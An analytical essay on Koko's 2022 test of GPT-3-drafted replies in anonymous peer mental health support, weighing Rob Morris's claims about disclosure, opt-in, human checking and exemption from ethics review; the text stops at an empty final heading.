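# How Rob Morris and Koko Defended Their GPT-3 Test in Peer Mental Health Support

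## What Koko tested and what Morris first announced

Koko is a nonprofit online service where anonymous users give each other emotional support. For a few days in October 2022, it let users who were answering posts request a draft from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder and chief executive, described the trial on Twitter on 6 January 2023. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them, which Morris disputed over the following days. Much of his defense depends on how the service worked and on the wording of a few tweets.

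### Koko before the test

Morris studied psychology at Princeton and then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in media arts and sciences at MIT, according to Stanford Law School's short speaker biography, *Robert Morris*. Gupta recounts in *He sold his mental-health startup to Airbnb* that Morris struggled with depression at MIT, fell behind and took a leave of absence. He caught up largely thanks to Stack Overflow, a website where strangers answer programming questions for free. The idea for Koko came from this period, when Morris wondered whether strangers could also help with distressed thinking.

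Morris tried to find out through his doctoral project, a web platform called Panoply. A user wrote down a stressful event and their reaction to it. Other users then named the faulty pattern in the reaction, such as predicting the worst or assuming they knew what other people thought, and suggested a kinder way to interpret the event. Psychologists call this reinterpretation cognitive reappraisal. Morris and two colleagues compared Panoply with a standard writing exercise in a three-week study of 166 people with symptoms of depression. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2015 that Panoply did better across the board. Its users logged in 21 times on average, against 10 for the writing group. Because a peer service only works if somebody is there to answer, Morris hired about 1,000 online workers, trained them briefly, and had them write replies alongside the participants.

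Morris founded Koko as a company with Fraser Kelton and Kareem Kouddous to bring the Panoply method to the public, and in December 2015 the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures announced an investment. USV's *Introducing Koko* (2015) presented the product, then an iPhone app, as "crowdsourced cognitive therapy". The firm was most excited by Morris's finding that the people who gave the most help appeared to benefit the most themselves, which would make writing replies part of the treatment.

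In January 2017 Koko released its chatbot onto two Reddit forums without warning, and users objected because they had never opted in to having a bot analyze their words. In *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, the psychologist Grohol (2023) treats that episode as a first offense and the GPT-3 test as the second. Morris sold the startup to Airbnb, where he worked as a data scientist, then left in 2021 and relaunched Koko as a nonprofit. By January 2023 his co-founder Kelton worked on product at OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, and sat on Koko's advisory board.

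At the time of the controversy, Koko's website listed over 2 million users, most of them adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). In an earlier paper by Koko's own team, *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, Morris (2018) reported a survey of 496 users with a mean age of 18.24 years and a standard deviation of 5.8. The paper describes the majority as young adults, but the low mean and wide spread imply that a good many were minors. Koko did not ask users their age when they signed up for the version in that paper, so it could not have known which of them were children.

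### One exchange on Discord, with and without GPT-3

The GPT-3 test ran on Discord, a chat platform made up of separate communities called servers. Morris explained in Kantor's interview *We have to reach young people where they are* (2025) that a server's moderator can install Koko, which then sends a direct message to users who seem to be struggling. Koko's chatbot, Koko Bot, runs the exchange from there.

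Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) describes how a reporter tried the service in January 2023, after the test had ended. Koko Bot first asked the reporter to choose the problem's topic from a menu that included dating, school, eating disorders and discrimination. It then asked the reporter to write the problem down and tag the "most negative thought" in it, and sent the post to another user. While the reporter waited, Koko Bot asked for help with a post from someone who had trouble loving themselves. It offered a choice of openings, including "I've been there" and "Sorry to hear this :(", and asked the reporter to add a few sentences.

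A supporter, the user who answers a post, may have written in with a problem of their own a minute earlier. Supporters are volunteers, not clinicians. On its Discord page, Koko promised "real people who truly get you" and said outright that they were not therapists.

The recipient, the user who asked for help, gets the reply through Koko Bot and never talks with the supporter directly. The version Morris described in 2018 allowed no back-and-forth. A post could be up to 950 characters long and a response up to 600, and the recipient rated each response good, ok or bad. Software screened the exchanges for abuse and signs of crisis, and Koko referred users at risk of harming themselves to crisis services.

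The GPT-3 test changed one step in this chain. A supporter looking at a post could write a reply alone, as before, or choose an option called "With Koko", which sent the post to a version of GPT-3. This version was fine-tuned (trained further) to answer such posts positively, according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model returned a draft within seconds, and the supporter could send it unchanged, edit it first, or discard it. If the supporter sent it, the recipient got a notice that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

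Morris showed the feature at work in a two-minute video that he linked in his thread. He plays a supporter responding to a short post from someone who is having a hard time and writes badly of themselves, and he asks GPT-3 for a reply instead of writing one. He was impressed by how much the model made of so little text, and he says in the video that within seconds it had written "a really nice, articulate response". He promoted the feature as making a helper "more efficient and effective". On Koko's blog, in the days after the thread, he compared the drafts to the starter message a social network offers on a friend's birthday. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well-being* (2023) calls them "a response option that a human could adapt".

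The change is a little bigger than that comparison suggests. A birthday greeting is a formality, and most people know that the platform prompts it. A reply on Koko goes to someone who has just written down their worst thought about themselves and has been promised a real person who understands. If USV was right that helpers gain from the work of helping, the supporter loses something too, because sending a finished draft requires no reappraising.

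### The thread of 6 January 2023

Morris began his first tweet with "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people — using GPT-3". In the next tweets, he called the trial an experiment and explained that Koko had used a "co-pilot" approach, with humans "supervising the AI as needed", on about 30,000 messages. Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* preserves the opening of the thread. Morris then reported that recipients had rated messages "composed by AI (and supervised by humans)" significantly higher than messages that humans wrote alone (p < .001), and that response times had fallen by 50%, "to well under a minute".

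Morris's phrase "we did this on about 30,000 messages" could refer to the drafts Koko offered or the AI-assisted messages supporters sent. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, which drew on an interview with Morris, reports that supporters sent 30,000 assisted messages. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says Koko offered drafts on 30,000 posts and supporters accepted about half the time, which would mean roughly 15,000 assisted messages. Across 4,000 recipients, the first count averages seven or eight assisted messages each, and the second fewer than four.

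The ratings also need careful interpretation. A p-value below .001 means that, if recipients liked the two kinds of message equally, a gap at least as large as the one Koko saw would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. That is good evidence that the gap was not a fluke, but it doesn't show how large the gap was, and with this many messages even a slight preference would produce a p-value that low. Supporters also decided for themselves when to ask for a draft. They may have done so more often on easy posts, or the keener supporters may have done so more often than the rest, and either pattern would raise the scores of assisted messages even if GPT-3 had written nothing better. The ratings record whether recipients liked a message, and none of the figures in the thread show whether they felt any less hopeless the next day.

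After the good news, Morris announced that Koko had dropped the feature anyway, writing "we pulled this from our platform pretty quickly". His reasons were about authenticity, and Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) quotes the main ones. He wrote that "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty", that an "I understand" from a machine sounds false because machines have not lived a human life, and that a reply generated in three seconds "feels cheap somehow", however elegant it is. He did not give up on the idea altogether, and pointed to Woebot, a mental health chatbot that tells users from the start that they are talking to a machine.

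Overall, Morris's announcement was a warning about a system he had built and then decided against. But one sentence changed how people read the rest: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

Readers understandably inferred that Koko had not told recipients at first where the messages came from. "Once people learned" implies that people did not know at first, and the only people the thread had counted were the 4,000 who received support. The sentence also came after the news that recipients preferred the assisted messages, so readers could infer that recipients had liked the replies until they learned their source. Morris later said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, but nothing in the sentence suggests that reading.

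The line also matched Koko's earlier findings. In 2016 the company tested a bot that answered posts by searching an archive of old replies and presenting the best match as its own. Users rated 79% of its answers ok or good, but clearly preferred those from their peers. A follow-up experiment with 1,284 people kept the replies the same and varied only the stated author. The replies did worse when Koko attributed them to a machine (p = .02). Anyone who knew that research would have expected recipients to like a message less after learning that a machine had helped to write it, and would have had little reason to read Morris's tweet any other way.

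Most journalists read it the same way. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko had used the chatbot "without informing recipients", and Canadian Healthcare Technology wrote that users "were not initially informed". *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* also reported that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned of the machine's part, and that Koko then ended the test. The thread contains no such result. Its one comparison of ratings favored the assisted messages, and its sentence about people learning of the machine's part gives no number. Several headlines also named ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, after the test was over.

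### The first reaction

*Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, an article on psychiatrist.com, reported that more than 1,200 people had responded within days and that most condemned the test. The media strategist Eric Seufert called it "profoundly unethical". Christian Hesketh, who describes himself as a clinical scientist, wrote "Wow I would not admit this publicly". Others accused Koko of exploiting vulnerable people and then sharing the results for attention. Elizabeth Marquis, a user-experience researcher at the software company MathWorks, told Vice that an experiment is hard to judge from a tweet thread, but she considered it a red flag that Morris had tried this on people seeking support and had not said how they consented or whether anyone had reviewed the ethics.

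Hesketh shared her two complaints, and the dispute centered on them. Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in research after the researchers have explained its purpose, risks and benefits. An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that reviews research on people to protect them, normally before the research begins. Morris's thread had called the test an experiment and reported a p-value, as a researcher would, and people judged him by the rules researchers must follow. He began to reply the next day, saying that the feature had been opt-in, that everyone had known about it, and that a university would have classed such a study as exempt.

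## Were supporters and recipients told, and did a person check each reply?

Morris made most of his corrections within a week of the thread. They are fairly consistent with each other, and if they are accurate, Koko never hid the bot's role from anyone.

### Morris's account

On Saturday 7 January, Morris tweeted "some important clarification". He said Koko had not been "pairing people up to chat with GPT-3, without their knowledge", and admitted that he could have worded his first tweet better. "This feature was opt-in," he wrote, adding that "Everyone knew about the feature when it was live for a few days." Canadian Healthcare Technology quotes these tweets and a statement he gave the news site Insider the same day. In the statement, he said Koko had offered supporters suggestions "to help them write more supportive responses more quickly", and had removed the option after realizing that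 it "felt like an inauthentic experience".

Morris told Vice that recipients had known about the machine's part "from the start", because each assisted message carried the label, "which they could decide to read or not". Koko had also introduced users to the idea when they joined. He conceded that his line about people learning that a machine was involved "was not stated clearly".

Morris followed with a post on Koko's blog on Monday 9 January. In the post, Koko said without qualification that every time a supporter used GPT-3, "the message receiver saw that Koko Bot helped". In an interview with Gizmodo that week, Morris called the affair a misunderstanding. He said that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, and that he had posted the thread to be open about the technology.

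Later in January, Morris said he "misspoke" in the thread, according to Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy*. He recalled that recipients got a notice with the words "Someone replied to you, cowritten by Koko bot", and that "they really liked it". According to the article, a human approved each reply before Koko Bot delivered it.

On this account, Morris tested a feature that everybody involved knew about, then described it in one badly written sentence. Some journalists accepted his explanation. New Scientist revised its article to include the label, and Fast Company Middle East stated outright that users knew the bot was helping.

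The label very probably existed. Morris described it in much the same words to several outlets, and none of them found an assisted reply without it. But Vice, Gizmodo and New Scientist all relied on Morris for the wording, and none quotes a recipient.

### Who could opt in

The claim that the feature was opt-in is accurate for supporters. If *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* is right that supporters accepted the offer of a draft about half the time, they evidently felt free to refuse it.

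Recipients had no comparable choice. By the time a recipient saw the label, a supporter had already passed the recipient's post to GPT-3. The recipient could only decide whether to read the reply, and had to do so just after asking for help. Skipping one reply may not have mattered much, since others were probably coming. The archive Morris described in 2018 had 339,983 usable responses to 72,785 posts, or nearly five per post. But Morris never mentioned a setting that let recipients ask for replies from people alone.

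In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) recommend a setting of that kind. They built a tool that drafts and revises replies for an imitation of a Reddit support forum, then interviewed 15 people who had tried it. They point out that the supporter saves effort and gains confidence, while the recipient, who may never have agreed to AI help, can feel that less human attention went into the reply. Morris's word "opt-in" covers only the supporter, but most of his critics were worried about the recipient.

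The timing of the test weakens Morris's claim about onboarding. He told Vice that users "correspond with our bot all the time" and that they "were introduced to this concept during onboarding". "This concept" could mean the bot in general or replies it had helped to write. He was more definite with Gizmodo, which understood him to mean the replies. Yet the feature was live for only a few days in October 2022. Someone who joined Koko that September could have learned during onboarding that a bot ran the service, but probably not that it would soon draft whole replies. Koko could have put existing users through onboarding again or sent them an announcement, but Morris didn't say that it did either. The label was probably the only notice of the bot's new role for people who had joined before the test.

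### What the label left out

Recipients who read "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" correctly learned that both a person and the bot had been involved in the reply. But users already knew Koko Bot as the program that carried their messages and offered supporters stock openings, so a recipient could reasonably have thought that the supporter had picked one of those openings and written the rest.

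The label did not mention GPT-3 or artificial intelligence, or indicate that the bot might have written every word or that Koko was trying the feature out. The wording was also the same whether the supporter had completely rewritten the draft or sent it untouched, so recipients could not tell from it which they had received. Morris told Vice that he had begun to notice which replies were "largely unedited by the help provider", and that this "changes the dynamic in my opinion".

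Kim and colleagues object to simple AI labels for this reason. Accepting one suggested phrase is quite different from submitting a finished draft, so they suggest separate categories for replies that AI generated, revised or lightly assisted. It would be unfair to expect all these distinctions in a one-line chat notice from 2022, but a notice that an AI program had drafted the reply and another user had approved it would have been barely longer than the one Koko used.

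Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports in Nature that supporters saw a disclaimer with the drafts: "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond." They didn't know at the time that GPT-3 was writing the replies.

This seems to contradict Morris's tweet that "Everyone knew about the feature", unless "the feature" refers only to a bot suggesting replies. He may well have meant that, and the tweet could then be true of supporters. But he was answering people who were upset about GPT-3, which he had named in the first line of his thread, so they would naturally have thought he meant that everyone knew about GPT-3.

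Koko had used almost the same disclaimer before, in the 2018 experiment that varied only the stated author of a reply. People had written all the replies, but the bot introduced the supposedly machine-written ones with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought". Morris and his co-authors say they made the wording "intentionally equivocal and submissive" in the hope that users would forgive the system if it failed. A supporter could learn very little from the disclaimer about what had produced the draft.

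That matters for safety as well as for honesty. A supporter who mistakes a suggestion for one of the bot's stock lines has some reason to assume that someone at Koko wrote it and thought it suitable. But GPT-3 composed each draft on the spot, and the supporter was probably the first person to read it.

### What the human check amounted to

No draft reached a recipient unless a supporter sent it. This safeguard separates the GPT-3 test from a chatbot that talks directly to people in distress. Edwards draws the same distinction more cautiously in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, writing that a human intermediary "could preview the message before sending it".

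Morris's descriptions of the check vary. In the thread, he wrote that humans were "supervising the AI as needed", which sounds like occasional oversight, but in the later interview he said a human approved every reply. Both descriptions fit the design if approving meant pressing send and supervising meant making changes. A person had to press send, but could do so without reading the draft carefully.

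If the response time of "well under a minute" runs from opening a post to sending a reply, it limits how carefully a supporter could have checked each reply. Posts and responses in the 2018 archive averaged about 223 characters each, or roughly 40 words, so an ordinary reader would need about 20 seconds to read one of each, which leaves time for a small edit. A post and a reply of the maximum length total nearly 300 words, and a careful reader would need more than a minute just to read them. Most supporters could therefore have read what they sent, but they could rarely have rewritten much of it.

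It is also unlikely that anyone else checked the replies. If "a few days" means five, 30,000 assisted messages is one every 14 seconds around the clock, or one every 29 seconds on the lower estimate of 15,000. Koko's 2018 system screened exchanges with software and human moderators, but in defending the test Morris relied on the supporter to check the drafts and did not cite moderation.

The size of the audience doesn't show which count is right. With nearly five replies per post, someone who posted once or twice could easily have received four assisted messages or eight. It would be more useful to know the share of drafts that supporters edited or threw away. Supporters reportedly accepted the offer of a draft about half the time, but that figure doesn't cover what they did with the draft afterwards. The human check was close to a formality if they sent nine drafts in ten unchanged, whereas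 Morris's word "co-pilot" was fair if they changed most of them.

John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, doubted that supporters were equipped to do the checking. He told Gizmodo that peer support can be very effective when peers have appropriate training, but that users of systems like Koko get none and the services are essentially untested. He thought AI made both problems worse. He also said that anyone who goes beyond the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, because people who seek mental health support are vulnerable. Koko's six-word label didn't mention GPT-3, so it fell well short of that standard.

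Koko has a decent answer to the concern that its supporters were untrained. The same peers wrote all the other replies on the service, and a GPT-3 draft might often have been kinder and safer than what a distressed teenager would write alone. The higher ratings are at least consistent with that. But catching a bad draft takes a different skill from writing a good reply. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over a person's even when the machine is wrong. Evi-Anne van Dis, a clinical psychology researcher at Amsterdam UMC, told the magazine that people tend to accept even "beautiful nonsense". As an example of what a chatbot might miss, the article describes a severely underweight person who asks how to lose weight. Koko's menu of topics included eating disorders, and an untrained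 supporter could easily approve a warm, fluent answer to such a post.

Some people who tried PeerPen had similar worries. Two told Kim and colleagues that when the tool supplied the text first, they felt they were cleaning up its work instead of writing with its help. One of them feared that a user might send somebody in distress the words "I'm really glad to hear that" without reading the full draft.

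### Who found that it "didn't work"?

Morris's account of the label makes his most notorious sentence, that it "didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped, harder to understand. If recipients saw the label from the start, they had it in view when they gave their high ratings and did not learn about the machine later. It is then unclear which people he meant.

Morris said the people who "learned" that a bot was involved were himself and his team, but NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) reports that he was referring to peer supporters. The word "learned" fits neither group, because the team had built the feature and the supporters had pressed a button to use it, so both knew about the bot from the beginning.

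His other remarks suggest that Morris and his team had probably learned to recognize GPT-3's style, and that the replies lost their warmth for them once they could. He told Vice that "you start to pick up on the flavor of these messages over time", and added "(at least to me)". He described the drafts to Gizmodo as well written but formulaic, with "some tells". In the Fast Company Middle East interview, he said that after a year of playing with the technology he could read a reply and think it sounded right, yet "I don't feel supported". This would explain the tweet, but it also makes the tweet much weaker evidence, because it reported the impression of the people who ran the test, and the ratings from recipients pointed the other way.

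Scientific American gives a third version, in which Koko's leaders found that users could often tell when a reply came from a bot and disliked those replies once they knew. The magazine adds in parentheses that, according to Morris, the app carried a note about the AI's role. If users disliked replies they knew were machine-written, and a label on every reply let them know, the assisted replies should have scored badly, but they scored better than the others. This version could still be true if many recipients missed the label or didn't understand it, but then Morris could no longer say that everyone knew.

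Morris reported that in Koko's 2018 experiment, users rated 60.6% of replies good when Koko credited them to a peer and 51.6% when it credited them to a bot. Yet the assisted replies of October 2022 were rated higher than unassisted ones despite their label. GPT-3's drafts may have been good enough to outweigh the label's effect, or "in collaboration with" may have put people off less than "I'm just a robot". Many recipients may also have ignored the label. To distinguish these explanations, Koko would have needed to show the label to only some recipients, but Morris reported only the overall comparison.

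Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that people value a supportive message less when they believe AI helped produce it. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI produced it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) comes closest to Koko's case. Its participants perceived less empathy and support in a reply attributed to a human if they believed AI had aided it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a notice much like Koko's, "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", and found that readers treated the labeled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In *The illusion of empathy*, average authenticity ratings fell from 3.78 to 2.08 after readers learned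 that an AI had written a message. They fell almost as far, from 3.80 to 2.15, after readers learned that the author was a person they didn't know, so part of the emptiness Morris noticed may come with any reply from a stranger. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no penalty. Its participants preferred AI-written relationship advice whichever author the label named, but 31% of them failed a recall check, which suggests that many had not registered the label.

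Several people in the PeerPen study expected to react badly as recipients, and one told Kim and colleagues that an AI-written comment would be "a violation of trust". Kim and colleagues warn that these imagined reactions are not direct evidence of how people seeking support would feel. Some participants also thought that once a community knew such a tool was available, its members would start to doubt the replies that people wrote on their own.

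## Did the test need formal ethics review?

Morris also argued that Koko had nothing to submit to a review board. In a statement to Insider, quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, he said the GPT-3 test was "just a product feature explored" and not a university study. According to Edwards, he added on Twitter that he did not plan to publish the results. He said everyone has to consent before using Koko, the test involved no deception and no further risk, and Koko collects no email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses or usernames. He concluded that the test would have counted as "exempt" research if a university had run it. He told Vice that earlier Koko research "along these lines, but with more complexity" had also been exempt.

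These points support two different defenses. If the test was only product development, it wasn't research in the legal sense and needed no exemption. The points about consent, risk and anonymity support an exemption, which matters only if the test was research. Morris could argue both because he offered the exemption as a fallback, but neither defense settles whether a careful organization would have asked for a review.

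### What the law required

The main US rules on human research are in a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which requires institutions to submit their proposals to an IRB and obtain informed consent from participants. According to the legal reference site Health Information & the Law, federal money cannot go to human research that doesn't meet the rule's requirements. Morris said Koko had no federal funding, so the Common Rule did not apply to it.

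Some press coverage got this point wrong at first. Edwards wrote that it is illegal in the US to do research on people without their informed consent unless an IRB waives it, then added a correction that the law he had cited covers only federal research. Gizmodo withdrew a similar sentence but gave a different reason, that IRBs sometimes grant exceptions to the consent rules. That is true but irrelevant, because no IRB was involved. The body of the Gizmodo article correctly says that Koko's experiment "didn't need or receive IRB approval", but it goes too far in adding that a private company in this position can do basically whatever it wants to its customers, since privacy and consumer protection law still apply.

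The article also mentions that the Food and Drug Administration requires IRB review. This requirement covers tests of products the agency regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. Koko offered support from peers and told users that these peers were not therapists, so it could reasonably argue that the rules didn't apply.

State law is a small weakness in Morris's position. Maryland applies the federal standards to human research regardless of who funds it, and a service with over 2 million users very likely had some there. That law could have applied to Koko only if the test counted as research.

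### Was it research?

The Common Rule, as quoted in Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Companies often study their customers for other reasons. Michelle Meyer points out in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* that work to assure or improve the quality of a company's own product falls outside the definition.

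Whether an investigation is research depends on its purpose when it was designed. Morris's lack of plans to publish is only a clue to that purpose, because a scientist whose paper never appears has still done research, and a company can describe a product test in public without turning it into research. Koko compared the ratings of two kinds of message and calculated a p-value, as many product teams would. Morris did announce the result publicly, and he told Vice that he wanted to temper enthusiasm about GPT-3 replacing therapists, which is a lesson for the whole field. But he drew that lesson in January from a test in October, and nothing he said shows that Koko designed the test for that purpose, so he has a fair case on the definition alone.

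At Koko, though, the same experiment could be both a product test and research. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock reported on 39,450 people who had joined Koko in 2017. Koko had randomly assigned them to two versions of the app as part of what the paper calls "ongoing quality improvement efforts". Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. All of these users got a list of crisis services, and those in the treatment group also got a short intervention meant to overcome their reluctance to use those services. The team registered the study as a clinical trial and published it in a psychology journal.

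### Would a university have called it exempt?

If the test was research, the category that fits it best is "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless manipulations of what people do or experience. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), this category covers only adults, and only if the subject "prospectively agrees to the intervention and information collection". An advisory committee to the US health department turned the category into a list of ten questions, which HHS (2017) published. The committee's advice is not binding, but it is a good guide to how a university would have approached Koko's test.

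Koko's test does well on several of the questions. Users' ratings are an acceptable kind of data, and if Koko kept no identifiers, as Morris said, the test also meets the privacy condition. A kind reply to a sad post is not obviously harmful. By contrast, the committee would refuse the exemption to a study in which college students use a simulated dating app and all get rejected, because many would feel humiliated. GPT-3's drafts were supposed to make people feel better, but a reviewer would have wanted to know what happened when someone seeking support read a bad one.

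It is less clear whether the test was short enough. The committee wants the whole intervention to last no more than a few hours on a single day, and it rejects a study that plays music to nursing home patients every night for two weeks. One reply on Koko takes seconds to read, but anyone who received assisted replies on several days would have been over the limit.

Users' ages are a clearer reason that the exemption fails. Koko's website indicated that most of its users were adolescents, and one example post in Morris's 2018 paper comes from a user who mentions being 17. Koko could not have kept minors out of a test with 4,000 recipients without checking ages, and Morris did not claim that it had.

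Koko's test also lacked the prior agreement needed for an exemption. According to the committee, only research with knowing participants qualifies. In its example, a study that changes the timing of a walk signal and films pedestrians is exempt only if they agreed in advance. Koko's recipients were in much the same position, since the label reached them together with the reply. Supporters did choose to use the drafting feature, but that was not agreement to take part in a study.

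Morris's answer was that every user consents to the service. The terms quoted in his 2018 paper allowed Koko to share usage data for "research, analytics, or similar purposes". If the 2022 terms were similar, users had agreed to the analysis of ratings but not to AI drafting the replies. The committee's standard isn't demanding. It would exempt a study of restaurant tipping whose participants know only that there will be a survey and that they will learn some details afterwards. For adult users, a sentence or two of notice before they posted could have been enough to meet it.

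The decision was not really up to Morris, either. The Common Rule does not specify who decides, but the federal Office for Human Research Protections advises institutions not to let researchers exempt their own studies, because of the conflict of interest. Universities usually leave the decision to the IRB or its staff. A former IRB chair told Morris on Twitter that he couldn't make the decision himself, as Edwards reported in the first version of his article. When Morris said the test "would be exempt", he was therefore predicting someone else's decision, and he was probably wrong.

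The committee notes that some studies that don't qualify for the exemption can go through expedited review, in which one or more experienced reviewers act for the full board. A university might well have approved Koko's test after asking for a clearer notice and a plan for minors.

### The earlier research that Morris called exempt

Morris did not say which earlier study he meant, although Canadian Healthcare Technology describes it as published. The best match is the 2018 paper on Koko's empathic bot, which also compared users' ratings of human and machine replies. Its section on participants relies on the user agreement and mentions neither an IRB nor an exemption. An IRB may still have exempted the study, especially since one author worked at Northwestern University.

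The experiment in that paper would fit the benign interventions category even less well than the GPT-3 test does, because Koko misled roughly a third of the participants about who had written the replies. The committee allows deception only when participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them.

Two other Koko papers do mention a university's IRB, and neither reports an exemption. Harvard's IRB approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data" for Jaroszewski and colleagues. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) evaluated three self-help courses that Koko offered on Tumblr, including one for teenagers who harm themselves. Users completed the courses 6,179 times. After consulting Stony Brook University's IRB, the team treated the work as "nonhuman subjects research", on the grounds that it was a completely anonymous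 program evaluation.

It is easy to confuse these decisions, but they have different consequences:

- Exempt research is still research on people. The Common Rule excuses it from most requirements because the risk is low.
- A waiver of consent is an IRB's permission to go ahead without asking participants. The IRB still reviews the study, and it has to find, among other things, that the risk is minimal and that the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise.
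- "Not human subjects research" means that the Common Rule does not apply to the work at all. A university can reach this conclusion when its own researchers never deal with the participants and cannot identify them from the data.

When a university makes the last of these decisions, it is judging only its own part in a project, so its partner may still be experimenting on people.

### The crisis-resource trial

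This happened in a trial that Koko ran in August and September 2022, shortly before the GPT-3 test. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias et al., 2023) reports the results. Morris and the Stony Brook psychologist Jessica Schleider were co-authors.

Koko's software looked for more than a thousand words and phrases associated with crisis on platforms including Tumblr and Discord, and directed the people who used them to a chatbot. They saw Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, and the chatbot asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested they were at risk, Koko randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The control group received the number of a crisis hotline. The other group received a one-minute exercise with a quiz, a cat GIF and questions about triggers and ways of coping. The exercise produced a safety plan and also gave details of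 a hotline.

The trial had 374 participants aged 18 to 25. Ten minutes later, those who had received the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness than the control group. They were also more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources Koko gave them. These results are encouraging for such a short exercise, but ten minutes is too short to show whether anyone was safer the next day.

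Stony Brook's IRB determined that the work was not human subjects research. Schleider explained that nobody at the university had recruited participants or collected data. Koko's staff had designed the study, and her lab had only analyzed de-identified data from an evaluation that Koko had already planned. That is a sensible account of Stony Brook's responsibility, but it means that the determination covered only the analysis. The IRB did not judge whether Koko should have experimented on people in crisis or whether they had consented.

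Morris defended the design by comparing it with what social media companies already did, which was usually to show only a hotline number. He said asking for additional consent at that moment would "churn out a ton of people" and keep them from getting help. He declined to say whether the participants had meaningfully consented.

His worry about consent is serious, because a person in crisis may well close a window with a form in it. But that is a reason to ask an IRB to waive consent. Koko could also have given everybody the hotline number first and then asked whether they wanted to try a short exercise as part of a study. His argument is even weaker for the GPT-3 test, because peers were already answering posts on Koko and could still have helped a recipient who turned down AI drafts.

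Morris was already familiar with these issues. In a 2019 paper, Jaroszewski and colleagues, including Morris, called it an unanswered ethical question how aware users should be that an app might be experimenting on them. They also asked whether experiments in health apps should have to offer more benefit relative to their risks than experiments in other apps, because health app users are more likely to be vulnerable.

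### Should Koko have asked for a review anyway?

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, thought the GPT-3 test plainly needed formal ethics review. He told Insider that experiments on people with mental illness call for "special sensitivity", and that an ethics committee should examine them closely before, during and after. He also objected that the intervention was not standard care and that no professional group had verified that it worked or set out its risks. This second objection is too broad, because it also applies to the replies that Koko's untrained users wrote by themselves, which no professional group had verified either.

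Caplan wrote in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that it was unclear whether users had known about the test, and that it was highly unethical if they had not. He wanted clear consent, privacy protection, a notice that the technology was experimental, and an independent committee to make sure that the disclosures included any conflict of interest. Koko had a potential conflict to disclose, because Kelton had a role at OpenAI and a seat on Koko's advisory board. There is no sign that this influenced the test, but an outside committee would probably have asked about it.

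The research ethicist Camille Nebeker and her co-authors write in *Building the case for actionable ethics in digital health research* that startups, technology giants and nonprofits now do work once left to academic scientists, but that product research in the technology industry has not had to follow the same rules to protect participants. They think this can raise the risk of harm, and that standards become critically important once a product has implications for health. Their argument applies to Koko even if every recipient read and understood the label, because a recipient can know that a bot helped to write a message and still be unable to judge whether the test was safe. Somebody outside the company could have made that judgment.

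One argument in Morris's favor is that expecting ethics review only of companies that measure what they do gives them a reason not to measure. If Koko had given every supporter GPT-3 drafts and never compared the ratings, few people would have asked about an IRB, although recipients would have faced the same risks and nobody would have learned anything. Morris published his failed experiment and was criticized for it, but John Torous, the psychiatrist who criticized the test in Gizmodo, also regretted that digital mental health companies tend not to publish theirs.

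That is a reason to make review quick, and perhaps to extend it to risky features that nobody calls experiments, but hardly a reason to skip it. A small private organization could also get a review. In *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, a study of companies that look for signs of illness in people's voices, nine of the eleven startups had obtained an ethics review, three of them through commercial or central IRBs. *Exploring Ethics*, an article on digital health companies, recommends review for research on people even where the law doesn't require it, and notes that journals typically insist on it. Koko didn't plan to publish, so it lacked that incentive, but its users needed protection just as much.

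Morris partly accepted this. He told Gizmodo that whether such work outside academia should go through an IRB "is an important question" for the whole industry to discuss, and that he shouldn't have tried to discuss it on Twitter. He had earlier said that the test would have been exempt. He now treated the question as open, though he did not say that Koko should have sought a review in October.

### The law in 2026

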